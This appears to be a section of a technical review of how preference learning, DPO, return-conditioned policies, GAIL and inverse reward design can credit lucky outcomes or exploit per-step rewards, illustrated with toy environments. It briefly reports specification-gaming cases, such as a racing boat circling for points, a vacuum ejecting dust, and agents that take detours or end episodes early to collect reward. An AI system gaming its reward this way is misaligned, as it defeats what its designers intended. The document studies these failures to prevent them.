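MaxEnt IRL weights each path by how well it turned out, so it treats lucky outcomes as if they were chosen. Methods that learn from comparisons, or that imitate episodes with high returns, can make the same error, even if they never infer a reward. This depends on whether the method averages an action's good and bad results before assigning the action credit.

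### Comparisons that go through a reward

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between the summed rewards of two clips. With the true rewards of RiskyPath, it predicts that a rater prefers the lucky shortcut to the safe route 73% of the time. The comparison-based learner still avoided the shortcut because it assigned the difference between good and bad outcomes to the later states. Lucky and unlucky shortcuts begin with the same state-action pair, so only those states can explain why one wins and the other loses. The learner therefore raises the reward of $s_2$ and lowers that of $s_3$. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tries the shortcut in the real environment, lands in $s_3$ half the time and averages the results.

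The comparisons give little information about how bad $s_3$ is, though. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater with a synthetic one, it indicated which clip had the higher return but not by how much. Suppose the learned reward is 0 in $s_0$ and $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$. Any negative reward for $s_3$ then puts every pair of clips in the right order, because no clip contains both $s_2$ and $s_3$. At the task's even odds, even a reward of −0.1 keeps the agent off the shortcut, since the shortcut's average learned return is 1.8 and the safe route's is 3. But if the shortcut succeeded 80% of the time, its average learned return would be 3.12. The agent would then take the shortcut, and its average return under the true reward would be −76.8.

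Training usually pushes the penalty beyond −0.1, because a wider gap makes the recorded answers more probable. How far depends on details such as regularisation, which penalises large network weights. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so their model never gives the better clip more than a 95% chance of being chosen. A larger penalty hardly improves the fit once the gap exceeds a few points.

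Raters' mistakes can supply some of the missing information, because people confuse two clips more often when the clips are close in value. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that without such mistakes, even unlimited comparisons based on summed rewards may fail to identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour. But mistakes reveal little about the size of a disaster. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater makes about one mistake in 22,000 comparisons when the gap is 10 points, so few datasets could distinguish a loss of 10 points from a loss of 400.

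The proof also covers clips of a single transition and tasks in which trajectories can differ in length, such as EarlyTerm, where the agent can end the episode early. Every state there has the same reward, so clips of equal length always tie. Freire and colleagues found that the comparison-based learner kept its random initial reward. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random actions.

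### Counting wins

A simpler method would skip the reward and make an action more likely whenever a trajectory that contains it wins a comparison. On RiskyPath, this method loses all information about the size of the disaster. The safe route returns 3 in every row of this table:

| Chance that the shortcut succeeds | Average return of the shortcut | Comparisons it wins against the safe route |
|---|---|---|
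| 50% | −198 | 50% |
| 60% | −157.6 | 60% |
| 90% | −36.4 | 90% |
| 99% | −0.04 | 99% |
| 99.8% | 3.19 | 99.8% |

A learner that counts wins favours the shortcut when it succeeds 60% of the time, although the shortcut is worth taking only when it succeeds more than 99.75% of the time. Changing the reward of $s_3$ from −100 to −1,000,000 would not change the result of any comparison.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Applied to trajectories, it assumes that

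$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[u(\sigma^1)-u(\sigma^2)]\big)},\qquad u(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the one the agent had before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may depart from it. The formula looks like the Bradley-Terry model with the log-probabilities of actions in place of rewards, but this substitution causes a problem when outcomes are random. A reward function can account for a bad episode by giving $s_3$ a low reward, but a policy can't lower the probabilities of all the actions in $s_3$, because they have to sum to 1. Training can adjust only the choice in $s_0$, which is the same in lucky and unlucky shortcuts.

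Suppose the reference policy picks its first action at random and always moves on from $s_1$, and the rater always prefers the higher return. If the shortcut succeeds 60% of the time, the policy that best fits comparisons between the two routes takes the shortcut with probability 60% when $\beta=1$ and 98% when $\beta=0.1$. If the shortcut succeeds 50% of the time, the best-fitting policy takes it with probability 50%. Its expected return is then −97.5, about the same as for random actions.

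The missing quantity is $L_t$, the luck in each transition, from the analysis of MCE IRL. For the policy that is optimal when departures from the reference have a cost, the return of an undiscounted trajectory is

$$R(\tau)=V(s_0)+\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t L_t.$$

When two trajectories start in the same state, $V(s_0)$ cancels, but the effect of luck remains, and DPO ignores it. This is harmless when a language model writes text on its own, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text. It matters when an agent's environment responds unpredictably and the raters judge by results.

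### Judging the decision instead of the result

Raters might not judge by results. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$Q^*$ is again the expected return from taking an action and then behaving optimally, and $V^*$ is the value of the best action. Regret is zero for an optimal clip and positive for any other. The preference formula is the same, except that negated regret replaces the summed reward.

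One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape costs some reward, so a model based on summed rewards ranks the first clip higher. The regret model ranks the second higher, provided that its driver acted optimally. Another example is buying a winning lottery ticket, which is a bad decision with a good result.

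For random environments, the definition needs some care. Knox and colleagues begin with a deterministic version, which subtracts the clip's reward and the value of its last state from the value of its first state. They then remove the effect of chance from each transition. On RiskyPath, this correction changes the ranking:

| Episode | Summed reward | Deterministic regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
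| Safe route | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky shortcut | 4 | −1 | 201 |
| Unlucky shortcut | −400 | 403 | 201 |

A rater who judges by regret rejects a lucky shortcut as firmly as an unlucky one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses regret-based preferences to learn a policy directly. If a policy maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus, the log-probability of an action is proportional to its advantage, $Q-V$, which is a softened form of negative regret. The method replaces the advantages in the preference model with log-probabilities, so it needs neither a reward nor reinforcement learning. This substitution remains valid in a random environment because regret already excludes luck. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also cites criticism of reward-based preference models as a reason to use this approach.

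A mismatch between how raters judge and how the learner assumes they judge can be harmless or dangerous, depending on its direction. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards. With enough data, the learner could then treat the optimal advantage as the reward. On RiskyPath, this would give the shortcut a reward of −201 and the safe action 0, so the agent would still take the safe route. More generally, a policy's expected sum of optimal advantages is its expected return minus the best possible expected return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change in the same environment without discounting. If the environment changes, those advantages may be wrong. In the opposite case, where raters judge by results but the learner assumes regret, contrastive preference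 learning counts wins just as DPO does.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than summed reward and led to better policies. But they collected those preferences on a deterministic task, so the results don't show how people judge a gamble that paid off. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. For raters who judge outcomes in a random environment, they suggest using the deterministic version of regret, which would again rank the lucky shortcut first.

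A designer who wants safe behaviour from a direct method therefore has to find out what the raters are judging. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions. On RiskyPath, a rater who watched one lucky shortcut and didn't know the odds couldn't tell whether taking it was a good decision.

### Policies that ask for a high return

The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a neural network of the kind used for language models. It learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the history so far and the return still to come, without a reward model or comparisons. To use it, an engineer enters a high target return, and the agent takes the actions that the network predicts.

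Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to show what such a network learns from unlimited data. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ now stands for the policy that produced the episodes and $g$ for the target return, then

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}.$$

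An action becomes more likely if it led to the target more often than the other actions did. Its outcomes in the remaining episodes have no effect.

If the recorded episodes on RiskyPath come from random actions, a quarter are lucky shortcuts, a quarter are unlucky shortcuts, a quarter follow the direct safe route, and the rest involve waiting in $s_1$. Only lucky shortcuts return 4, so an agent with a target of 4 always takes the shortcut and gets an average return of −198. An agent with a target of 3 always takes the direct safe route, as the expert does. A common alternative is to imitate the better half of the episodes, which gives an even mixture of shortcuts and safe routes and an average return of −97.5, the same as for DPO at even odds.

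Unlike MaxEnt IRL, this method doesn't use the transition probabilities or model a demonstrator's behaviour, but it still selects lucky trajectories. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice among three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is a worse gamble. When the recorded actions are random, a third of the episodes with a reward of exactly 1 come from the second action. A policy that copies all the episodes with a reward of 1 therefore averages −0.17 instead of 1, and more data can't fix this.

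Paster and colleagues also prove that an agent trained by conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it if and only if knowing that an episode achieved the goal gives no extra information about the episode's random transitions. The form of planning as inference that Levine reviews violates this condition. An early draft of the proof used only the current state and action, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. The corrected theorem requires the policy to take the whole history as input.

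### Replacing returns with averages

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which keeps the supervised learning but changes the number that the policy is trained on. A neural network first sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. It is trained to make a trajectory's cluster informative about the agent's actions, while a second network is trained to predict the next state using the cluster. The first network is penalised if the cluster improves that prediction, so it learns not to group trajectories by luck. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages.

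On RiskyPath, a successful clustering would group lucky and unlucky shortcuts and label both −198, while the direct safe route would keep its label of 3. ESPER still uses whole trajectories, but an agent with a target of 3 takes the safe route, and no cluster is labeled with a return of 4.

Paster and colleagues tested it on the choice among three actions and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded episodes come from an agent that only stacks pieces in that column. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return over three seeds. The maximum return on every task is 1. Conservative Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the values of actions from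 recorded data.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports the decision transformer's result in Connect Four inconsistently. The table gives 0.80, but the text gives at most 0.2 (a 60% win rate). The lower figure is more plausible, because a simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24. In 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better when trained on all five million frames than on 5% of them, as the theory predicts for an error caused by conditioning on luck.

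In a deterministic environment, the ideal clustering puts each trajectory in its own cluster, so ESPER becomes an ordinary return-conditioned method. Its results on nine sets of simulated robot data were broadly similar to the decision transformer's. ESPER's main weaknesses are that its clustering can vary from run to run and is sensitive to its settings, and that it needs a reasonably good model of the environment.

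### How much randomness is too much

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which return conditioning works without such a remedy. Suppose that every action has one usual result and that the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes from each starting state achieve the target, and that the target falls by the reward received at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H$ steps, the policy's expected return then falls short of the target by at most

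$$\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2.$$

With no randomness after the start, the bound is zero, so asking for the best possible return gives optimal behaviour if the data contain it. On RiskyPath, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.25 for the lucky return. After rescaling the rewards, the bound is 75, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 5.

A lower target solves the problem on RiskyPath, but not in every case. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice in which, with their $\epsilon$ set to 0.01, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad action 1% of the time. The policy that collected the data took the good action only 1% of the time. Successes are therefore equally likely to have come from either action, and a policy conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds on 50% of attempts when 99% was possible. Every episode either succeeds or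 fails, so no better target exists.

Even when luck plays no part, return conditioning generally can't combine a good beginning from one episode with a good ending from another, whereas value-based methods can. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the number of episodes return conditioning needs grows exponentially with the horizon. On most of the standard robot datasets they tried, value-based methods did better than return conditioning, although none of those tasks had random transitions. Return conditioning did well on a small set of human demonstrations of moving a pen, where value-based methods tended to be unstable.

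### Successes, thresholds and averages

By 2026, researchers understood better when imitating success is safe, but they had not removed the basic limitation. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same Bayes formula to steer a policy towards targets for several objectives at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists imitating lucky trajectories among the fundamental limitations of decision transformers.

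Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies a policy trained on the actions from successful episodes only:

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of eventual success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the chance of success from that state overall. Russo proves that this update can't make the policy worse if success is exactly what one cares about. The 50% success rate in the previous example is well below 99%, but it is also well above the original policy's rate of about 2%. The successful episodes do contain luck that the new policy can't recreate. But when the only outcomes are success and failure, an action's average outcome is its success rate, so the update loses no information about how bad a failure is.

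When returns differ in size, Russo first rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. On RiskyPath, a lucky shortcut always counts as a success, the direct safe route does so 99.8% of the time, and an unlucky shortcut never does. If the policy starts by choosing actions at random, one update lowers the probability of the shortcut from 50% to 33%, and ten updates lower it to about 0.1%.

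The same ten updates hardly affect the choice in $s_1$. Waiting there loses one or two points on a scale of 404, so the probability of moving on rises from 50% to only about 51%. Russo identifies this slowness as the characteristic failure of exact success conditioning. In his example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one update raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. It would take about 230 updates to bring the probability of choosing the worse option below 1%. The failure is easy to notice, because the relative size of the expected improvement exactly equals a measure of how far the policy moved.

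Thresholds speed this up, but they also bring luck back. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 have an average reward of 0.5, with individual rewards usually near 0 or 1. The last reliably pays about 0.9. One update with the faithful labels raises its probability from 1% to only 1.8%. Counting an episode as a success only if its reward exceeds a moderately high threshold works much better, because the good option passes far more often than the others. With a threshold close to 1, the other options pass more often than the good one, and the policy ends up worse than it started.

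Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeatedly updating a policy by weighting each action by its expected return converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. The proof covers a broad class of random environments with nonnegative rewards. It also assumes exact expected values, as Russo's main results do, so neither paper shows how large networks trained on limited data would behave.

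Whether imitating successful episodes rewards luck depends on how the episodes are weighted. If each episode counts in proportion to its return, an action's total credit is proportional to its average return, so a disaster counts in full. The exponential in MaxEnt IRL and a high threshold on return both give extra credit for unusually good results and almost ignore how bad the worst ones are.

### When later actions reveal the luck

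A small test environment in the reinforcement learning library ALF produces a related error without any exponential or threshold. In Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.simple.stochastic_with_risky_branch* (2019), the agent makes two choices and receives a reward at the end. If it first takes $a_0$, it is equally likely to reach a state where $a_0$ gives a reward of 2 or a state where $a_1$ gives a reward of 1. If it first takes $a_1$, it reaches a state where $a_0$ gives 1.8. Any other second choice gives 0.

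An agent that responds correctly to the state it reaches earns 1.5 on average after $a_0$ and always earns 1.8 after $a_1$. The description in the code correctly gives $a_1$ as the best first action but swaps the values, assigning 1.5 to $a_1$ and 1.8 to $a_0$. The library's published documentation, *alf.environments.simple*, contains the same mistake. The code that runs the environment uses the correct rewards.

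The error arises when a learner estimates an action sequence's value from past episodes. When a competent agent takes $a_0$ twice, the first $a_0$ has almost always led to the state where the second gives a reward of 2. The average recorded reward for $a_0,a_0$ is therefore nearly 2, which is higher than the 1.8 for $a_1,a_0$, so the learner may choose the risky branch. But an agent that committed to $a_0,a_0$ in advance would receive 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.

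The error gets worse as the agent that produces the data improves. If the agent picks the correct second action with probability $c$ in either state, the average recorded reward for $a_0,a_0$ is $2c$. With random second actions this is 1, the true value of the fixed plan, and the learner chooses the safe branch. Once $c$ exceeds 0.9, it chooses the risky branch. The correct value, 1.5, comes from estimating the value of the second action separately in each state and then averaging over the states that the first action might lead to.

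## When step-by-step rewards are exploited

MaxEnt IRL and return-conditioned policies go wrong because they give decisions credit for lucky outcomes. An agent that adds up per-step rewards and averages over random outcomes avoids that error, but it can still take a dangerous path, even where nothing is random. The rewards it collects later may outweigh the harm. If all the rewards have the same sign, the length of an episode can matter more than what happens in it. A learned reward can also be far too high in states that the learner has never seen.

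### Danger at a price

Suppose an agent loses 5 points for crossing a hazard and earns 1 point for each step on the far side. With $n$ steps left after the crossing, it earns $n-5$ points in total, so it crosses whenever more than five steps remain. A judge who looked at whole paths and rejected any that entered the hazard would never choose to cross.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites two older examples of agents that earn points by repeating themselves. A racing boat in a game circles to collect points instead of winning the race, and a vacuum cleaner ejects its dust to collect more. Designers can prevent loops like these by subtracting as many points for undoing a step as the step earned. If the vacuum cleaner lost a point for every point's worth of dust it let out, emptying and refilling itself would earn nothing. The hazard is harder to deal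 with, because the agent crosses it once and never has to come back.

The judge of whole paths does better here only because of what they count. Someone who compared whole paths by total points would also choose to cross. A designer can also turn the judge's rule into a per-step reward. If an agent can collect at most 1,000 points on the far side, a penalty of 1,001 for entering the hazard gives every path that crosses a lower return than staying put. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rewards are worth at most 99 points, so a penalty of 100 is enough.

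This works less well when every useful route carries some risk. With a penalty of 1,001, the agent gives up about one point of reward to lower its chance of entering the hazard by 0.1 percentage points, and the designer has to decide whether that trade-off is right. But under the strict rule, an agent that cared only about minimising its chance of entering the hazard might never leave its starting point.

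### Preferences that no sum can express

Some tasks remain out of reach whatever numbers the designer picks. Suppose a care robot visits a patient in the morning and in the evening, and can give a dose of medicine each time. One dose cures the patient, two are poisonous, and none leaves the patient ill. If the state records only the time of day, the robot's return is a morning reward plus an evening reward. Writing $m$ and $e$ for these rewards, with a subscript 1 for giving a dose and 0 for not giving one, we get

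$$(m_1+e_0)+(m_0+e_1)=(m_1+e_1)+(m_0+e_0).$$

The left side is the total return of the two good days, and the right side is the total return of the two bad days. These totals are equal, so no choice of rewards can give both good days higher returns than both bad ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such cases exist for three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. One of their examples has the same structure as the two doses. An agent has two actions in each of two states and should use each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are also optimal. Another example is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state records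 the agent's position but not its previous direction.

Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate therefore can't be sure of finding a suitable reward, even if each possible environment has one.

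Many cautious tasks can still be expressed with per-step rewards. Abel and colleagues used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. Their acceptable policies were so careful that, next to the fire, the agent chose a move that could not take it into the flames and relied on slips to make progress. An algorithm based on linear programming found a per-step reward for this behaviour, and a standard reinforcement learning method quickly learned an acceptable policy from it. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent fell slightly short of a perfect match on average, because that reward was too weak to produce so much caution.

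A preference about the distribution of total returns is harder to express. Suppose an investor can take the same bet in each of two rounds. The bet wins 3 or loses 2 with equal odds. She can absorb a loss of 2, but a loss of 4 would ruin her. If she must decide without seeing the first result, one bet earns 0.5 on average with no risk of ruin, while two bets earn 1 on average with a 25% risk. She prefers one bet, in either round, to none or two. As with the care robot, step-by-step rewards can't produce this ranking, because the expected returns of the two one-bet policies add up to the same total as those of the other two.

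*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could still do. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express these tasks, and concludes that most of the tasks do not meet them.

### Memory and constraints

The usual reply is to add the missing history to the state. One extra bit recording whether the patient has had a dose today lets a per-step reward penalise a second dose. If the investor's state includes her running total, a penalty for reaching −4 keeps her from ruin. Knowing the total also lets her do better by betting again only after a win, which earns 0.75 on average with no risk of ruin and is impossible for a policy without memory.

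Abel and colleagues consider only rewards that ignore history, so their results don't rule this out. But they doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. Twenty choices between two actions already give more than a million histories, so in practice someone has to decide which parts of the history the reward should use.

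A learner could try to work that out from human judgements of whole trajectories. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats this as multiple instance learning, in which each label applies to a collection of items and the learner infers what each item contributed. For the care robot, the label would be the patient's condition at the end of the day. If the model treated each contribution separately, it would have the same limit as a per-step reward, so it also needs a memory that makes the effect of the evening dose depend on what happened that morning.

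Another reply is to impose a constraint. The designer asks for the highest expected return subject to a limit $d$ on the expected number of hazard entries. A common way to solve this uses the per-step reward

$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a),$$

where $c$ is 1 for entering the hazard and 0 otherwise. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The agent still adds up rewards for single steps, but the designer no longer has to guess the price. In the example with 1,000 steps on the far side, $\lambda$ rises until crossing stops being worthwhile. The limit applies to an average, however, so it permits rare disasters, and it can't catch a dangerous combination of steps unless the state records the first of them.

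### Learning how much risk a person accepts

A designer can also keep per-step costs and change how the agent evaluates their total. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) infers a person's attitude to risk from demonstrations. It assumes that the person ranks options by a coherent risk measure, a rule from finance that turns an uncertain cost into one number. Such a rule must satisfy four conditions, including that diversifying never increases risk. The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

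Suppose the walker at the pond judges each option by the average return of its worst tenth of outcomes, and the ice breaks 5% of the time. Half of the worst tenth of crossings end in the water, so she values crossing at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. She walks around the pond for a return of 6, although crossing returns 7 on average.

Singh and colleagues use a theorem that makes an instructive contrast with the path model. In terms of returns, the theorem equates a coherent risk measure with the lowest expected return over a set of altered probabilities:

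$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_q[R].$$

Under the walker's rule, $q$ can make any outcome up to ten times as likely as it really is, which raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 50%. The path model also replaces the real probabilities, but with ones that favour the agent, and the penalty for doing so is only small.

A learner that wrongly assumes she maximises expected return can still predict her choices. When the chance of breaking, $p$, is at most 10%, she values the crossing at $10-600p$. A risk-neutral walker who valued a fall at −590 would value the crossing the same way. The learner would therefore predict every crossing correctly but overstate how bad a fall is by a factor of nearly twelve. An agent with that reward would accept a guaranteed loss of 500 points to stay dry, which she would never do.

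Singh and colleagues tested the approach in a driving simulator with ten participants, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With a minute of data from each participant, the risk-sensitive model predicted their driving more accurately than a model based on expected cost, especially when a collision was possible. The sample was small, but the participants ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral, so an algorithm that treats everyone as risk-neutral would model some of them incorrectly.

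### Rewards that always have the same sign

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the return of an episode with $T$ steps from $R$ to $R+cT$. If all episodes have the same length, their ranking doesn't change. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Some learned rewards have such a bias built in. GAIL turns the output $D$ of its classifier, here the probability that a pair came from the expert, into a reward. A common formula is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example of what can go wrong, using three states: $s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and then to the goal.

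For a learner that makes this detour, the best possible classifier gives 1/2 for the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The move back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the reward for moving to $s_2$ a second time. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

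Retraining the classifier doesn't remove the problem. When the learner copies the expert perfectly, the classifier gives 1/2 for both of the expert's moves. If the move back still earns nothing, the expert's route returns 1.38 and the detour returns 2.05, so the agent has an incentive to stop copying the expert.

The formula $\log D$ is never positive, so it has the opposite bias. AIRL's score can have either sign, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the untrained agent, so most scores are negative and the agent often learns to finish early. Different GAIL implementations get opposite results on EarlyTerm, the task in which the agent may end the episode or keep it going, and Freire and colleagues attribute this to such biases.

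The bias can make a disaster attractive to the agent. Suppose that on RiskyPath a learned reward is −1 for every step in $s_0$, $s_1$ or $s_2$, and that landing in $s_3$ ends the episode with no further penalty. The safe route and the lucky shortcut both return −5, while the unlucky shortcut, which ends in $s_3$, returns −1. The chance of disaster therefore raises the shortcut's expected return above the safe route's, so the agent takes the shortcut.

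The sign of the reward can also make a poor learner look competent. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that a reward with the right sign may produce good results without any expert demonstrations, because many tasks mostly require the agent to stay alive. A high score on such a task is weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* solves the problem while still scoring each step. It treats the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays for ever, and the classifier learns a score for that state like any other. In the three-state example, a perfect copy of the expert would then receive 0.69 at every step, even after reaching the goal. The detour replaces one of those rewards with 0, so it now lowers the total reward. Judging each episode once, at the end, as Żołna and colleagues did in BabyAI, also removes the bias. Both methods work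 because they stop giving the end of an episode an arbitrary value of zero.

### High scores in unfamiliar states

A learned score can be accurate on the training data but arbitrary elsewhere. Planning makes these errors more harmful because a planner searches for high scores, including those that are high by mistake. If 1,000 unfamiliar states are all really worth −1, and their learned scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average about 2.2.

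In *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The training maps contain no lava. When the robot later encounters lava, its reward there is more or less meaningless, and the robot may drive straight in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she was likely to write a reward if it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. For a reward that is a weighted sum of terrain features, with true weights $w$ and written weights $\tilde w$, the model is

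$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count that the written reward produces in training and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Since the training maps have no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on this probability. The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward, and it knows that it has learned nothing. It then samples several plausible sets of weights and looks for a path that does well under the worst of them.

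In the tests, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They did so even when the designer had no lava feature and the robot saw only 50 noisy numbers for each square. The task became much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as a target.

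The appendix compares two versions of worst-case planning. The robot can choose the worst set of weights once for the entire trajectory, or choose it separately at every step. Choosing at every step is always at least as pessimistic:

$$\sum_t\min_i w_i^\top\phi(s_t)\;\le\;\min_i\sum_t w_i^\top\phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a path crosses one square of red terrain and one of blue, both unfamiliar. One sampled set of weights gives red −10 and blue 0, and another gives red 0 and blue −10. Under either set, the whole path scores −10. Scoring each step separately gives each square its worst score, for a total of −20. If a detour over familiar ground scores −12, a robot that scores whole trajectories crosses the unfamiliar squares, while one that scores each step separately takes the detour.

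In the appendix's preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was "substantially more robust". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling causes the difference. For the trajectory version to be fully cautious, a single sample has to give every dangerous terrain a bad score. If there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting a bad score in each sample, the chance that at least one of 20 samples gives all five a bad score is only 47%. The step-by-step version needs just one bad score for each terrain, which can come from different samples, and 20 samples almost always provide that. The difference would shrink with unlimited samples, so the experiment favours step-by-step planning in practice but doesn't prove that it is better in principle.

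Both versions have drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The worst case also depends on an arbitrary zero point. An action whose features are all zero scores zero under every set of weights, so the robot chooses it over another action unless the other scores higher under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference, and in their comparison the average features from training worked best as that reference. They expect the robot will eventually need to ask the designer about unfamiliar terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on their method and also lists worst-case rewards per state and per trajectory as alternatives.

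A scorer of whole trajectories must still extrapolate, and there are usually far more possible trajectories than states, so a planner has more mistaken scores to choose from. But with step-by-step scoring, an agent that finds one state with a falsely high score can stay there and collect the undeserved reward at every step. Giving each episode a single bounded score limits how much the agent can gain from a mistake.

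### Summing distances to a goal

One proposed method seems to show that judging a single state leads an agent to take risky paths and that adding up scores along the path prevents this. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019), Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues train a network to estimate how many steps a policy takes to get from one state to another. The training examples are pairs of states from the same episode, so the estimate includes only cases where the agent reached the second state.

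They describe a choice much like RiskyPath. One route to the goal passes through one intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise gets stuck permanently. The other passes through two intermediate states and never fails. Whatever the value of $p$, the estimated distance to the goal is 2 by the risky route and 3 by the safe one, so an agent that always moves to reduce its estimated distance takes the risky route.

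The error comes from leaving out the failures. The same error occurs when a return-conditioned policy is based only on the episodes that achieved its target. If the distance fully accounted for failed attempts, the agent could judge each state by distance alone and still choose the safe route.

Hartikainen and colleagues propose using the distance as a cost at every step and minimising the total. They argue that this discourages risky actions because they may leave the agent far from the goal for a long time. However, their formal argument assigns no cost to terminal states, and they describe the state where the agent gets stuck as terminal. If this is taken literally, the risky route costs 2 + 1 = 3 and the safe route costs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the agent still takes the risky route for every value of $p$. Since the rewards are never positive, this is the same bias towards ending episodes early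 that *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* describes.

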